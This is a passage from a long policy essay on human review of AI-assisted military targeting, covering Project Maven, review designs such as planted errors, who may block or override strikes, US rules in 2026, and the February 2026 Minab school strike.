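Most of the rise in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but with so few cases this difference could easily be chance.

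Several other things changed at about the same time. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The Intercept (2020) dates the looser rules to March 2017, so they already applied for about nine of the 24 months in the "before" period. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes or the civilian deaths per strike, even without AI.

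Maven could have contributed too, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi considers it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Citing Katrina Manson's book, he also reports that the first Maven models were sometimes less than 10 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain. It is unclear whether that figure applies to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

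The number of deaths is in dispute. Airwars counts strikes attributed to US forces and gives a minimum death toll. The US military acknowledged no civilian deaths or injuries in Somalia in 2019, although its own documents listed seven reports that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of that year, according to The Intercept.

The analysis is therefore weak evidence that Maven caused civilian deaths. It is better evidence against the claim that AI had made strikes safer, because a large improvement in accuracy should have shown up in these figures unless the other changes cancelled it out. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no casualty figures.

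These data don't show whether a reviewer in Somalia saw a wrong detection and let it pass. To find out, the military would have needed to record what the machine detected, what the reviewer concluded and what later proved true. A well-designed review process produces those records routinely.

### A judgment before the machine's

The first of three changes to the review process is to have the analyst record her own answer before she sees the machine's. In the invented example, she would look at the satellite image of the two-storey building and write "unclear, perhaps a telephone exchange, 30 percent headquarters" before the screen showed the system's label. Without this step, she may look at the image mainly for signs that the label is right.

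The West Point experiment indirectly supports this design. Every participant who received advice had already answered, and wrong advice changed relatively few of those answers. But Kahn and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show how much the order helped. They also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. An analyst who answers first does both, provided that they work from the original evidence, not the system's summary of it.

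An analyst's first answer can also be wrong, and she may be reluctant to abandon it once she has written it down. When her answer differs from the machine's, she should therefore question the machine's assessment and name a check that would settle the disagreement. If she always kept her own answer when the two differed, the agency would gain nothing from having the machine.

This method also helps analysts catch omissions. Before opening the system's report on a proposed target, the analyst can list what she expects to find nearby, such as homes, a school or a clinic, and then look for each in a recent image. She is then more likely to notice if the report leaves out a clinic.

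The method works less well for patterns that only a machine can find. The analyst can still use other evidence to estimate how likely the conclusion is, write that estimate down, and then treat the pattern as further evidence with its own likelihood ratio.

### Planted errors

An agency can also insert assessments it knows are wrong into the ordinary queue and count how many the analysts catch. The analysts should know that the agency does this, but not which items are tests.

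Planted errors let an agency measure how often a reviewer catches wrong assessments. The agency finds out immediately when she accepts a planted error, whereas it may never find out that she accepted a real one. Suppose she receives two planted errors per shift and catches 30 of 40 over 20 shifts. The 95 percent confidence interval for her true detection rate is 60 to 86 percent, which is precise enough to show that she misses a substantial share. Comparing her detection rates in the first and last hours of the shift would also show whether fatigue affects detection, a question the experiments leave open.

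Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people become careless with a system that is almost always right, so more frequent errors should make them more careful. This is an inference, because the review compared systems of varying accuracy and did not test planted errors. Planting too many could lead reviewers to expect errors everywhere and refuse sound assessments, so the agency also needs to track wrongly refused assessments.

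The tests should include the faults that are hardest to see, because an easy one, such as a misspelt place name, would inflate everyone's score. A good set would include a seven-year-old land record, a quotation from a recalled report, and a summary from which someone has deleted the only mention of a school. The altered summary measures errors of omission directly.

A planted error must never reach a real decision. The software should keep every test item out of the system that passes nominations to commanders, and show the reviewer the result as soon as she answers. If the agency cannot guarantee this, it should run the tests on past cases in a separate exercise, even though reviewers will then know they are being tested and will probably do better than usual.

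### Reasons for accepting as well as refusing

Many review systems require an explanation only when a person disagrees with the machine. This makes accepting quicker than disagreeing, which matters most when the queue is long. The agency can remove this difference in time by requiring one sentence of explanation for either decision.

The sentence giving the analyst's reason for accepting an assessment should name an observation and its date. From "Image of 4 May shows eight trucks and an antenna; no civil directory checked", the next person can see what the analyst relied on. "Consistent with reporting" is too vague for that, and analysts could paste it into every record. A supervisor can check a few reasons a day against the evidence to see whether they are specific and true.

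The evidence for this requirement is the weakest of the three. None of the military experiments compared reviewers who had to justify acceptance with those who did not. Romeo and Conti's conclusion about critical engagement supports the requirement in general terms. So does the concern about what Dobos and colleagues call "moral buffering", in which people feel less responsible for a decision when a machine has recommended it. An analyst who writes down her own reason may find it harder to feel that the choice was the machine's. An agency could test this cheaply by requiring reasons from half its reviewers for a month and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

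The agency should record wrong acceptances and wrong refusals separately, because a single score for "trust in AI" would hide differences between them. The West Point cadets, for example, made fewer wrong acceptances than the civilians but showed no measured improvement in using correct advice.

### Fourteen minutes or an hour

All of this takes time, and the pace of targeting leaves little of it. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

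The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 20 analysts each work a 12-hour shift and together receive 1,000 assessments a day. That gives them 240 hours, enough to spend about 14 minutes on every assessment or an hour on each of 240. Of the 1,000 assessments, 50 are wrong. A 14-minute review catches 40 percent of errors, an hour-long review catches 90 percent, and reviewers never reject a sound assessment.

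| | 14 minutes each | An hour each, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments reviewed | 1,000 | 240 |
| Errors among them | 50 | 12 |
| Errors that pass review | 30 | About 1 |
| Share of passed assessments that are right | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Assessments left unreviewed | 0 | 760 |

The longer review looks much better only when the other 760 are left out of the count. If the agency releases them unreviewed, they add 38 errors, for a total of about 39, which is worse than giving everything a quick look.

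If it holds them back instead, only one error gets through, but 722 sound assessments are delayed. The invented losses used earlier were 100 for a mistaken strike and 10 for a missed target. If every delayed target were lost, the loss would be 7,220, compared with 3,000 from the 30 errors that pass a quick review. Holding them back is the better policy if the average loss from delay is less than about 4 per target, because most targets will still be there tomorrow, or if a mistaken strike is more than about 25 times as bad as a missed target.

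The agency can do better by choosing which assessments get an hour-long review. Reviewing 240 catches more errors than reviewing all 1,000 if those 240 contain at least 23 of the 50 errors. A machine checker that flags old records and missing citations might select them well enough, but errors it shares with the first system would go unreviewed. A person could sort the assessments instead, but at one minute each this would take nearly 17 hours and leave time for 223 full reviews.

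Dividing the time by purpose first is usually more sensible. If 150 of the 1,000 assessments are strike nominations and the rest are for background papers or for directing satellites, spending an hour on each nomination takes 150 hours. That leaves 90 hours for the other 850, or a little over six minutes each. Some of those quick reviews will miss errors, but those errors will lead to a paragraph that has to be corrected later or a wasted satellite pass.

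Analysts have less time than this on a real shift. If each analyst spends two hours on breaks and handovers, the total falls to 200 hours, and the six minutes become three and a half. Checking planted errors and writing down reasons take up some of that time too. When there are more strike nominations than the analysts can review at an hour per nomination, the commander has to find more analysts or take fewer nominations, because otherwise reviews will get shorter without anyone having decided that they should.

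## Who may approve, block or override an assessment

An analyst who has a full hour to review one target nomination may find a serious error in it. Whether her finding stops the strike depends on how her organisation divides the powers to judge an assessment sound, block it, override a block and order action.

### The four powers

A person can exercise several of these powers with one signature, so they are easy to confuse. Intelligence staff may forward a doubtful target because they expect the commander to weigh their doubts, and the commander may sign because he assumes the staff would have held back any target they doubted. The table shows who usually holds each power in the United States, though local orders vary.

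| Power | Intelligence production | Targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the assessment sound | The analyst, then the manager who approves the product | Target analysts, then the intelligence staff who vet the target |
| Block it | The analyst or the manager | Intelligence staff during vetting; operations staff during validation |
| Override a block | A more senior manager | The commander responsible for the target list, or a superior |
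| Order action | The policymaker or commander who reads the product | The commander with authority to strike |

In a US intelligence agency, an analyst drafts a product, other offices comment on it, and a manager approves it. Approval of a product is not an order to act. For a National Intelligence Estimate, which is the intelligence community's joint judgment, the heads of the agencies approve the text, and an agency that disagrees can include its dissent.

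In targeting, a nominated target goes through two checks before the commander decides on it. Intelligence staff lead target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate. Operations staff are responsible for target validation, which checks, with advice from a military lawyer, whether a strike would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. In the invented example of the two-storey building, vetting covers whether the army still holds the lease, and validation covers whether destroying a headquarters there would justify the risk to the neighbours.

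A validated target goes on a list, and the order to strike it may come hours or months later. Unless someone asks for a new check, the commander is relying on what was known when the target was vetted, so the list should show the vetting date.

Rank determines who may accept a risk, but it doesn't change how likely an assessment is to be true. If a general overrides a block and orders a strike on a building that is 60 percent likely to be a headquarters, the record should still give the likelihood as 60 percent.

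An example in a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, shows how a check can be left out of all these roles. Analysts ask a system for targets, and it returns a ranked list with sources, confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target seems about to move, he asks for options that use only forces already in the area, and the system proposes a weapon with a larger blast. He, a legal officer and the commander then weigh the greater risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. Nobody in the example is assigned to confirm that the target is correctly labelled, so all three could do their work conscientiously and still strike the wrong place.

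### What the law of war requires

The law of war limits everyone who holds these powers. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) points out that customary law contains similar duties.

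The duty to cancel continues after validation and the order, so a late objection still counts. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and AI may make more feasible. If a system can retrieve last week's image of a building in seconds, a commander will find it hard to argue that there was no time to check it.

Under Article 50 of the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* rejected such a legal presumption in its first edition, in 2015. The July 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

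Neither text sets a percentage. The presumption matters most when evidence is missing, because an analyst who has no current information about a compound does not have to prove that it is a school before she blocks the nomination. Whoever wants to strike has to show that it is military. But if an outdated database entry lists the compound as a barracks and the commander sees only that label, he has no doubt about its status. The presumption then protects the compound only if the analyst's doubt reaches him.

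### US rules on AI in late 2026

The main US rule on AI in national security is *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It orders agencies to adopt AI faster and test it rigorously, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping the use of AI within constitutional and privacy law. But it does not specify who may block or override an individual assessment.

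The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", so an AI system cannot be part of it. If an agency lets an AI checker approve assessments, the person who granted that authority remains answerable for the result.

The memorandum reduces companies' influence by requiring agencies to ensure that no vendor can disable a system, or materially change it without the government's approval. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz says the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The power to block an assessment therefore rests almost entirely with people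 inside the government.

The memorandum also rescinded its 2024 predecessor and the accompanying guidance, which had barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning to readers. The public text of the new memorandum has no equivalent rule, but it ordered a classified annex and a new governance policy, either of which could contain one. Directive 203's rules on describing sources still apply.

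### Directive 3000.09 and decision-support systems

The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classes a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, the weapon can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and the directive sets no minimum time or evidence for a decision. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons.

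Maven can help a commander choose a target and send the order, but it is not itself a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that policymakers have neglected such systems because a person still makes the final decision. By then, the software has selected the evidence and ranked the options, and the person may have no time to check either. An error in software that never had to meet the directive's standards for weapons can therefore lead to a strike. They want the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting, careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, and logs that investigators can read.

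CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes a different extension, which would treat software as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and direct force against them without further human intervention. This follows the directive's logic, since the definition depends on what a system does, not on whether it flies. But it would not cover a tool that only makes recommendations, which is how the military describes Maven's current use.

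Section 1524 of the House's 2027 defence bill would close more of the gap. It would extend the directive to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change".

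The extension would have drawbacks because planning software changes far more often than a missile does. A weapons-style review of every update could have delayed the overnight retraining that made Maven useful in Ukraine. The Senate's version partly addresses this concern by sorting systems into two tiers of risk, each with its own level of human judgment. It would also require training in how to question, override or disengage a system. A related U.S. Senate bill (2026), from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would guarantee people a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. That power would do little against a false claim about one building, because the system may be working as its designers intended.

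The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week later about the risks of a rapid revision, including the risk that it could limit commanders' and operators' judgment. In late July, an article in Just Security still described the update as pending. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest available to outsiders. The House and Senate provisions do not appear to be law yet; Congress usually votes on its final defence bill in December or January.

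Allied policies cover more kinds of system but are no more precise about who decides. NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, apply to military AI generally, including decision support. They require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight". In September 2025, 42 states went further and called for "meaningful human control" in talks on autonomous weapons, but Australia did not join them. An analyst working under any of these policies would still need local orders to know whether she could stop a nomination.

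### Whether human approval is a safeguard

The Pentagon usually answers concerns about these gaps by saying that people make the decisions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official replies that a human is always in the loop and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible.

Hudson objects that someone is not exercising independent judgment if they see only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data and have seconds to decide. Just Security warns that human oversight could become a "procedural formality", and asks whether someone who approves only the final output has any meaningful control if the mistake is in the underlying data. Oliverio reports that witnesses at the September hearing in Congress also doubted that human approval was enough.

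The pace of the Iran campaign gives the critics a strong case. Just Security cites reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. One person approving 1,000 targets in that time without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Several commanders probably shared the work, and staff may have vetted many of the targets before the war, so this is not evidence that anyone spent only 86 seconds on a target. To judge how much scrutiny the targets received, an investigator would need to know how many people approved them, what evidence those people saw and when staff last vetted the targets.

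Some defenders of military AI also distrust the phrase "human in the loop". Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writes that the phrase creates a false sense of security and that adding a person can increase the risk of accidents. When an F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps her hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than she could. She watches the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft. Kahn thinks AI could similarly take over technical details and leave people more time for larger choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law.

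A catapult launch gives much better feedback than a strike. The Navy learns within seconds whether the aircraft is flying, and it can compare thousands of launches. A commander may never learn whether the building he struck was a headquarters, so he has far less evidence that the system doesn't need him to intervene.

The military's argument also depends on what happens to the time that AI saves. In the army exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000. If even a tenth of the people freed up had moved to checking evidence, each target could have received more scrutiny than before. If they had moved to other work while the number of targets rose, each target would have received less scrutiny. The public figures cover staffing and speed, so they don't show which happened. The Pentagon could help by publishing the average hours of human review per target before and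 after Maven.

In a larger war, commanders might have little choice about the pace. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thinks targeting procedures designed for fighting insurgents are unlikely to be useful in a war with a rival such as China, where the pace and scale would be different. Waiting would probably do more harm in such a war, which is a reason to accept a lower probability for some strikes. But old records would be no more accurate, and a commander who drops a check should know roughly how many more mistakes to expect.

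### Crootof's case against the institution

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that the debate over whether to blame the AI or its operator leaves out the organisation that put them together. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) begins with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one of which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and the other ten civilians in 2021. In both, she writes, operators read ambiguous information as evidence of a lawful target. AI can repeat such mistakes faster and on a larger scale, and putting a person in the loop does not solve the problem, because people defer to machines and misread interfaces. She holds the Pentagon responsible for the result because it chooses the data, the design and the procedure.

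She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. It also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both the higher success rate and the lower rate of harm, so this correlation is limited evidence that extra checks make missions succeed. But it is evidence against the assumption that protecting civilians must make a force less effective.

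From 2022, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to work on reducing civilian harm. Crootof writes that Hegseth's Pentagon eliminated the positions and scrapped the policies, but Just Security describes the policies as intact on paper and severely short of resources. The difference matters little to an analyst with doubts about a target if the office she would have called no longer has staff.

Her Vincennes example is less convincing. She blames automation bias and a false fighter label from the Aegis system, but the 1988 investigation found the system's data were correct. The ship's poor display of altitude does support her wider point about design.

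Crootof also argues that an honest mistake may leave victims without a legal remedy, because war crimes require wilful conduct and a state is responsible only for a wrongful act. She proposes compensation for harmed civilians and more formal accountability for accidents, partly to give military institutions a reason to prevent them.

Blaming an institution can leave no individual accountable. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, much as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose. This is compatible with holding the institution responsible, because the commander can answer for the decision while the officials who set the staffing, data and pace answer for the conditions in which he made it. Punishing a commander who had 86 seconds and no access to the sources would do little to prevent the next mistake.

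### Who may block

An agency can let any analyst block an assessment, or it can let analysts only object and let a supervisor decide whether to block it. Both rules give the same results if the supervisor has time to review every objection. If she does not, an unreviewed objection stops the assessment under the first rule and has no effect under the second.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Analysts object to 40 of the wrong ones and to 100 sound ones. The supervisor has time to review half the objections of each kind and judges 90 percent of those correctly. As before, the losses are 100 for a mistaken strike and 10 for a missed target, or 10 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed warning.

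| | Any analyst may block | Only the supervisor may block |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assessments used | 12 | 32 |
| Sound assessments blocked | 55 | 5 |
| Total loss if they are strike nominations | 1,750 | 3,250 |
| Total loss if they are warnings of attack | 5,620 | 820 |

The agency should let any analyst block an assessment used for a strike. With these figures, that is the better rule if a mistaken strike is more than two and a half times as bad as a missed target. An analyst should be able to attach an objection to a warning but not stop it, unless someone wants to use the warning to justify striking first.

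The example leaves out how each rule may change people's behaviour. An analyst who can block freely may do so to protect herself, since nobody is likely to blame her for a target that was never struck. The agency can discourage this by requiring her to name the fact in doubt, and the check that would resolve it, whenever she blocks an assessment. It should also allow her to block only because of problems with the evidence. If she thinks a strike would be accurate but unwise, she can record her view, though that judgment belongs to validation.

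When only supervisors can block, junior analysts may stop raising objections because they expect nothing to happen. The Israeli analyst who found evidence of Hamas's plans could not get a meeting about them and had no way to make her commanders consider the evidence. After the Iraq war inquiry, the British Ministry of Defence issued a handbook telling staff that everyone can challenge. A right to challenge has fewer drawbacks than a right to block, but it works only if someone with authority must answer the challenge before the decision.

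### Who may override a block

Someone must be able to lift a mistaken block. An agency can let one person do so with a written reason, or require a second person to agree. Suppose the agency now has time to review all 140 blocks in the example. Suppose also that each reviewer judges 90 percent of cases correctly and that the two make their mistakes independently.

| | One person, with a written reason | Two people must agree |
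|---|---|---|
| Wrong assessments used | 14 | About 10 |
| Sound assessments blocked | 10 | 19 |
| Total loss for strikes | 1,500 | 1,230 |
| Total loss for warnings | 1,140 | About 2,000 |

For strikes, the second person reduces the loss by 270 before counting her reviews. Reviewing the 94 assessments that the first person wanted to release adds 94 to the loss if each review counts as 1, so the rule is still worthwhile. If she signs whatever he has signed, the reviews add to the loss and bring no benefit. She should therefore see the original evidence before his reason, and should not report to him.

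One person should be enough to release a blocked warning. A commander can also override an assessment that analysts have accepted. Declining to strike needs no second signature, but dismissing an accepted warning of attack should require one, because missing an attack is a worse mistake than heeding a false alarm.

Writing down the reason for an override takes a few minutes and gives investigators something to examine. It may also make a commander reconsider, although no experiment appears to have tested this with military overrides. "Operational necessity" is too vague to be useful. A better reason would be, "The block rests on a 2019 lease. A new image and two independent reports confirm military use." When a crew has seconds to defend itself, the commander can decide alone and write the reason afterwards.

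No override can make an unlawful strike lawful. If the evidence shows that the building is a school in ordinary use, the duty to cancel the strike remains even if two people have signed the override. Each override should apply to only one decision. Otherwise, an exception made for a fleeting target may become normal procedure.

The government already uses similar controls elsewhere. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy defense secretary can waive most of the directive's review of autonomous weapons "in cases of urgent military need". *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a federal law, requires the defense secretary to give notice of waivers. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head who makes an exception must report it in writing within 30 days, cannot delegate the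 report and can extend the exception for no more than a year. The public rules appear to contain no comparable requirement for a commander who strikes a target that an analyst has blocked.

An organization may also fail to follow its own procedures. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, by the government watchdog group POGO, notes that the Pentagon has established processes for identifying targets and approving strikes, and urges Congress to find out whether Pentagon leaders used them.

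### Suspending a whole system

Sometimes an analyst's organization should block a tool and not just one of its outputs. Hudson borrows the error budget from software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new versions once failures pass an agreed level. He proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend an AI system in comparable missions. The suspension would come with an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role.

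An automatic rule helps because nobody has to volunteer to slow a campaign down. But it would also give an adversary a reason to fabricate evidence of civilian deaths, so its value would depend heavily on who decides which evidence is credible. Suspending the software may also leave the fault in place. If the fault is an outdated record, analysts working by hand could use it the next morning. The suspension should therefore cover every target that depends on the suspect data, whichever tool or person nominated it.

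### What the record has to contain

A later reviewer can judge a block or an override only if the record shows what people knew at the time. In June 2026, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University proposed that intelligence agencies mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts behind them. Pfaff also proposed that agencies require ways to dissent and consider alternatives, use several AI models alongside human judgment, and teach analysts the weaknesses of AI. The last proposal was to keep audit logs, add validation steps and hold reviews after AI-derived judgments lead to mistakes.

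Recording the prompt is especially useful because its wording can influence the answer. Using several models will help less than Pfaff hopes if they make the same errors, as models from different companies often do. Her essay reports no test of its recommendations, so an agency should measure whether they help analysts catch planted errors.

For the two-storey building in the invented example, a short record could look like this:

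| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI contribution | Model and version; the exact prompt; the output as the analyst saw it |
| Checks | Image of 4 May opened, eight trucks counted; forty field reports searched, no brigade move found |
| Dissent | One analyst thinks the building is a telephone exchange |
| Decision | Accepted for another satellite pass, blocked for a strike; name, time and reason |
| Correction | Age of the lease record reported to the database's owner on 6 May; no reply yet |

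The commander has to receive the analyst's dissent together with the nomination. If it stays in a log that people open only after a disaster, it cannot affect his decision. The analyst should also learn how he answered it, so that she can correct him if he has misunderstood.

Several of the bills in Congress would require records. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would preserve records of targeting decisions, and the Senate's defence bill would create a repository of failures in autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate committee's rules also cover records of the data used to select targets. Just Security objects that the bills give little guidance on what investigators would need to reconstruct a decision, and that most focus on technical failures. A model that accurately repeats an outdated record has not malfunctioned, so a log of system failures might never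 include the error.

Pfaff's list does not mention correcting the source database, but a block without a correction protects only one decision. If twelve other nominations rely on the same 2019 land survey, blocking this one leaves all twelve in the queue. The analyst should send the correction to a named owner, who must, by a set date, either fix the entry or explain why it stands. Until then, the entry should carry a warning visible to every user and tool that retrieves it. The owner should also search for other targets and reports that used the entry, and tell the people who received them. The correction should stay open until someone looks up the building again and sees the new information.

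## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while it was full of children. A US intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the building in 2019, but nobody corrected the database that American forces use to develop targets, which still listed the site as a naval facility.

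The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account depends heavily on unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. These officials disagree about the part AI played.

### From naval site to school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese state media summary of a CNN report, describes three satellite images. In 2013 the base and the school shared one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. The image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows people playing in the schoolyard. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, anyone could see an outdoor play area there on Google Earth from 2017.

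The analyst's 2019 note never reached commanders because it was entered in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. The Los Angeles Times reported this, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. No public account appears to quote the note. Its wording matters because a reviewer would have learned much more from "now a school" than from "changes at the site".

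The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, the imagery's age alone cannot explain the mistake, because the fence had stood for at least three years by 2019. Whoever used the imagery either missed the fence or did not take it as a sign that the building had a new use. According to Yuan, CNN's sources said the intelligence on the school was ten years old, so it may have predated the fence.

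### The strike and the number killed

The strike came on a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week. According to Airwars (2026), a teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Iran's education ministry counted three missiles. No more than half an hour before the strike, staff had told parents that the school was closing, and many parents had not yet arrived.

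Newswav reports that at least six other strikes landed precisely inside the naval compound next door. The missiles that hit the school probably also went where planners had aimed them. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

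The best-documented death toll is from Airwars, which counted at least 157 people killed, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official total from 168 to 156, including 120 students, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus.

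The higher tolls mostly date from the first weeks. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in March. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The count of 168 children may be a mix-up, since 168 was also the early total for everyone killed.

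### MIDB, MARS and the warnings

The target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), should automate much of this, but The Decoder describes the transition as years behind schedule. The DIA oversees both systems. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, and in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

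Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its database entry. Nobody has explained publicly what each review involved, but several could have failed in the same way. A reviewer who checks a target file against the database it came from will find that they agree, and one who opens an old photograph will see the compound as it used to be. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) similarly argues that without comparing new images with old ones, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

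There were also too few people to do the work. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

Even without the analyst's note, the reviewers had reason to suspect a problem. Both MIDB and MARS showed that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, according to Yuan's summary of CNN's reporting. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", two sources told Cohen. The Pentagon's leaders were pressing for targets, and analysts had time to update only the most urgent records, such as those for missile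 launchers and aircraft. They left fixed sites for later, and many of those sites still had old records when the war began.

That order makes sense for finding the enemy, because launchers move and buildings do not, but it makes less sense for avoiding civilian deaths. If the record is outdated, a missile aimed at a launcher will often hit empty ground, while one aimed at a building will hit whatever the building has become. Fixed sites were also the easiest to check early, since an image from December would still have been useful in February.

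### Whether anyone vetted the target

It is not publicly known whether the school went through target vetting. The Decoder describes vetting as optional under current US doctrine. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but this comment is about what commanders should do and doesn't show what these commanders did.

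Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers usually look again at a preselected target 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and ask for a computer-vision comparison of images from different dates if they notice an anomaly. None of the sources knew whether anyone had asked for a comparison in this case. The obvious weakness is that the comparison most likely to reveal a change takes place only after a person has already noticed one.

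The remedy depends on whether vetting took place, which the inquiry could state in one sentence. If it did, it failed, and the people who do it should be given newer evidence. If it did not, the first remedy is to make vetting compulsory.

CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. The wider Pentagon strategy called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, but the administration ended that programme in 2025, as Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. With a map of schools near IRGC bases, staff might have caught this error, though there is no public evidence that a full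 team would have checked this building in time.

### The dispute over AI's part

Critics blamed AI within days. In March, however, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the people who collect intelligence and build target lists were to blame. They thought the compound had probably been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. The compound was fixed and already known, they said, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

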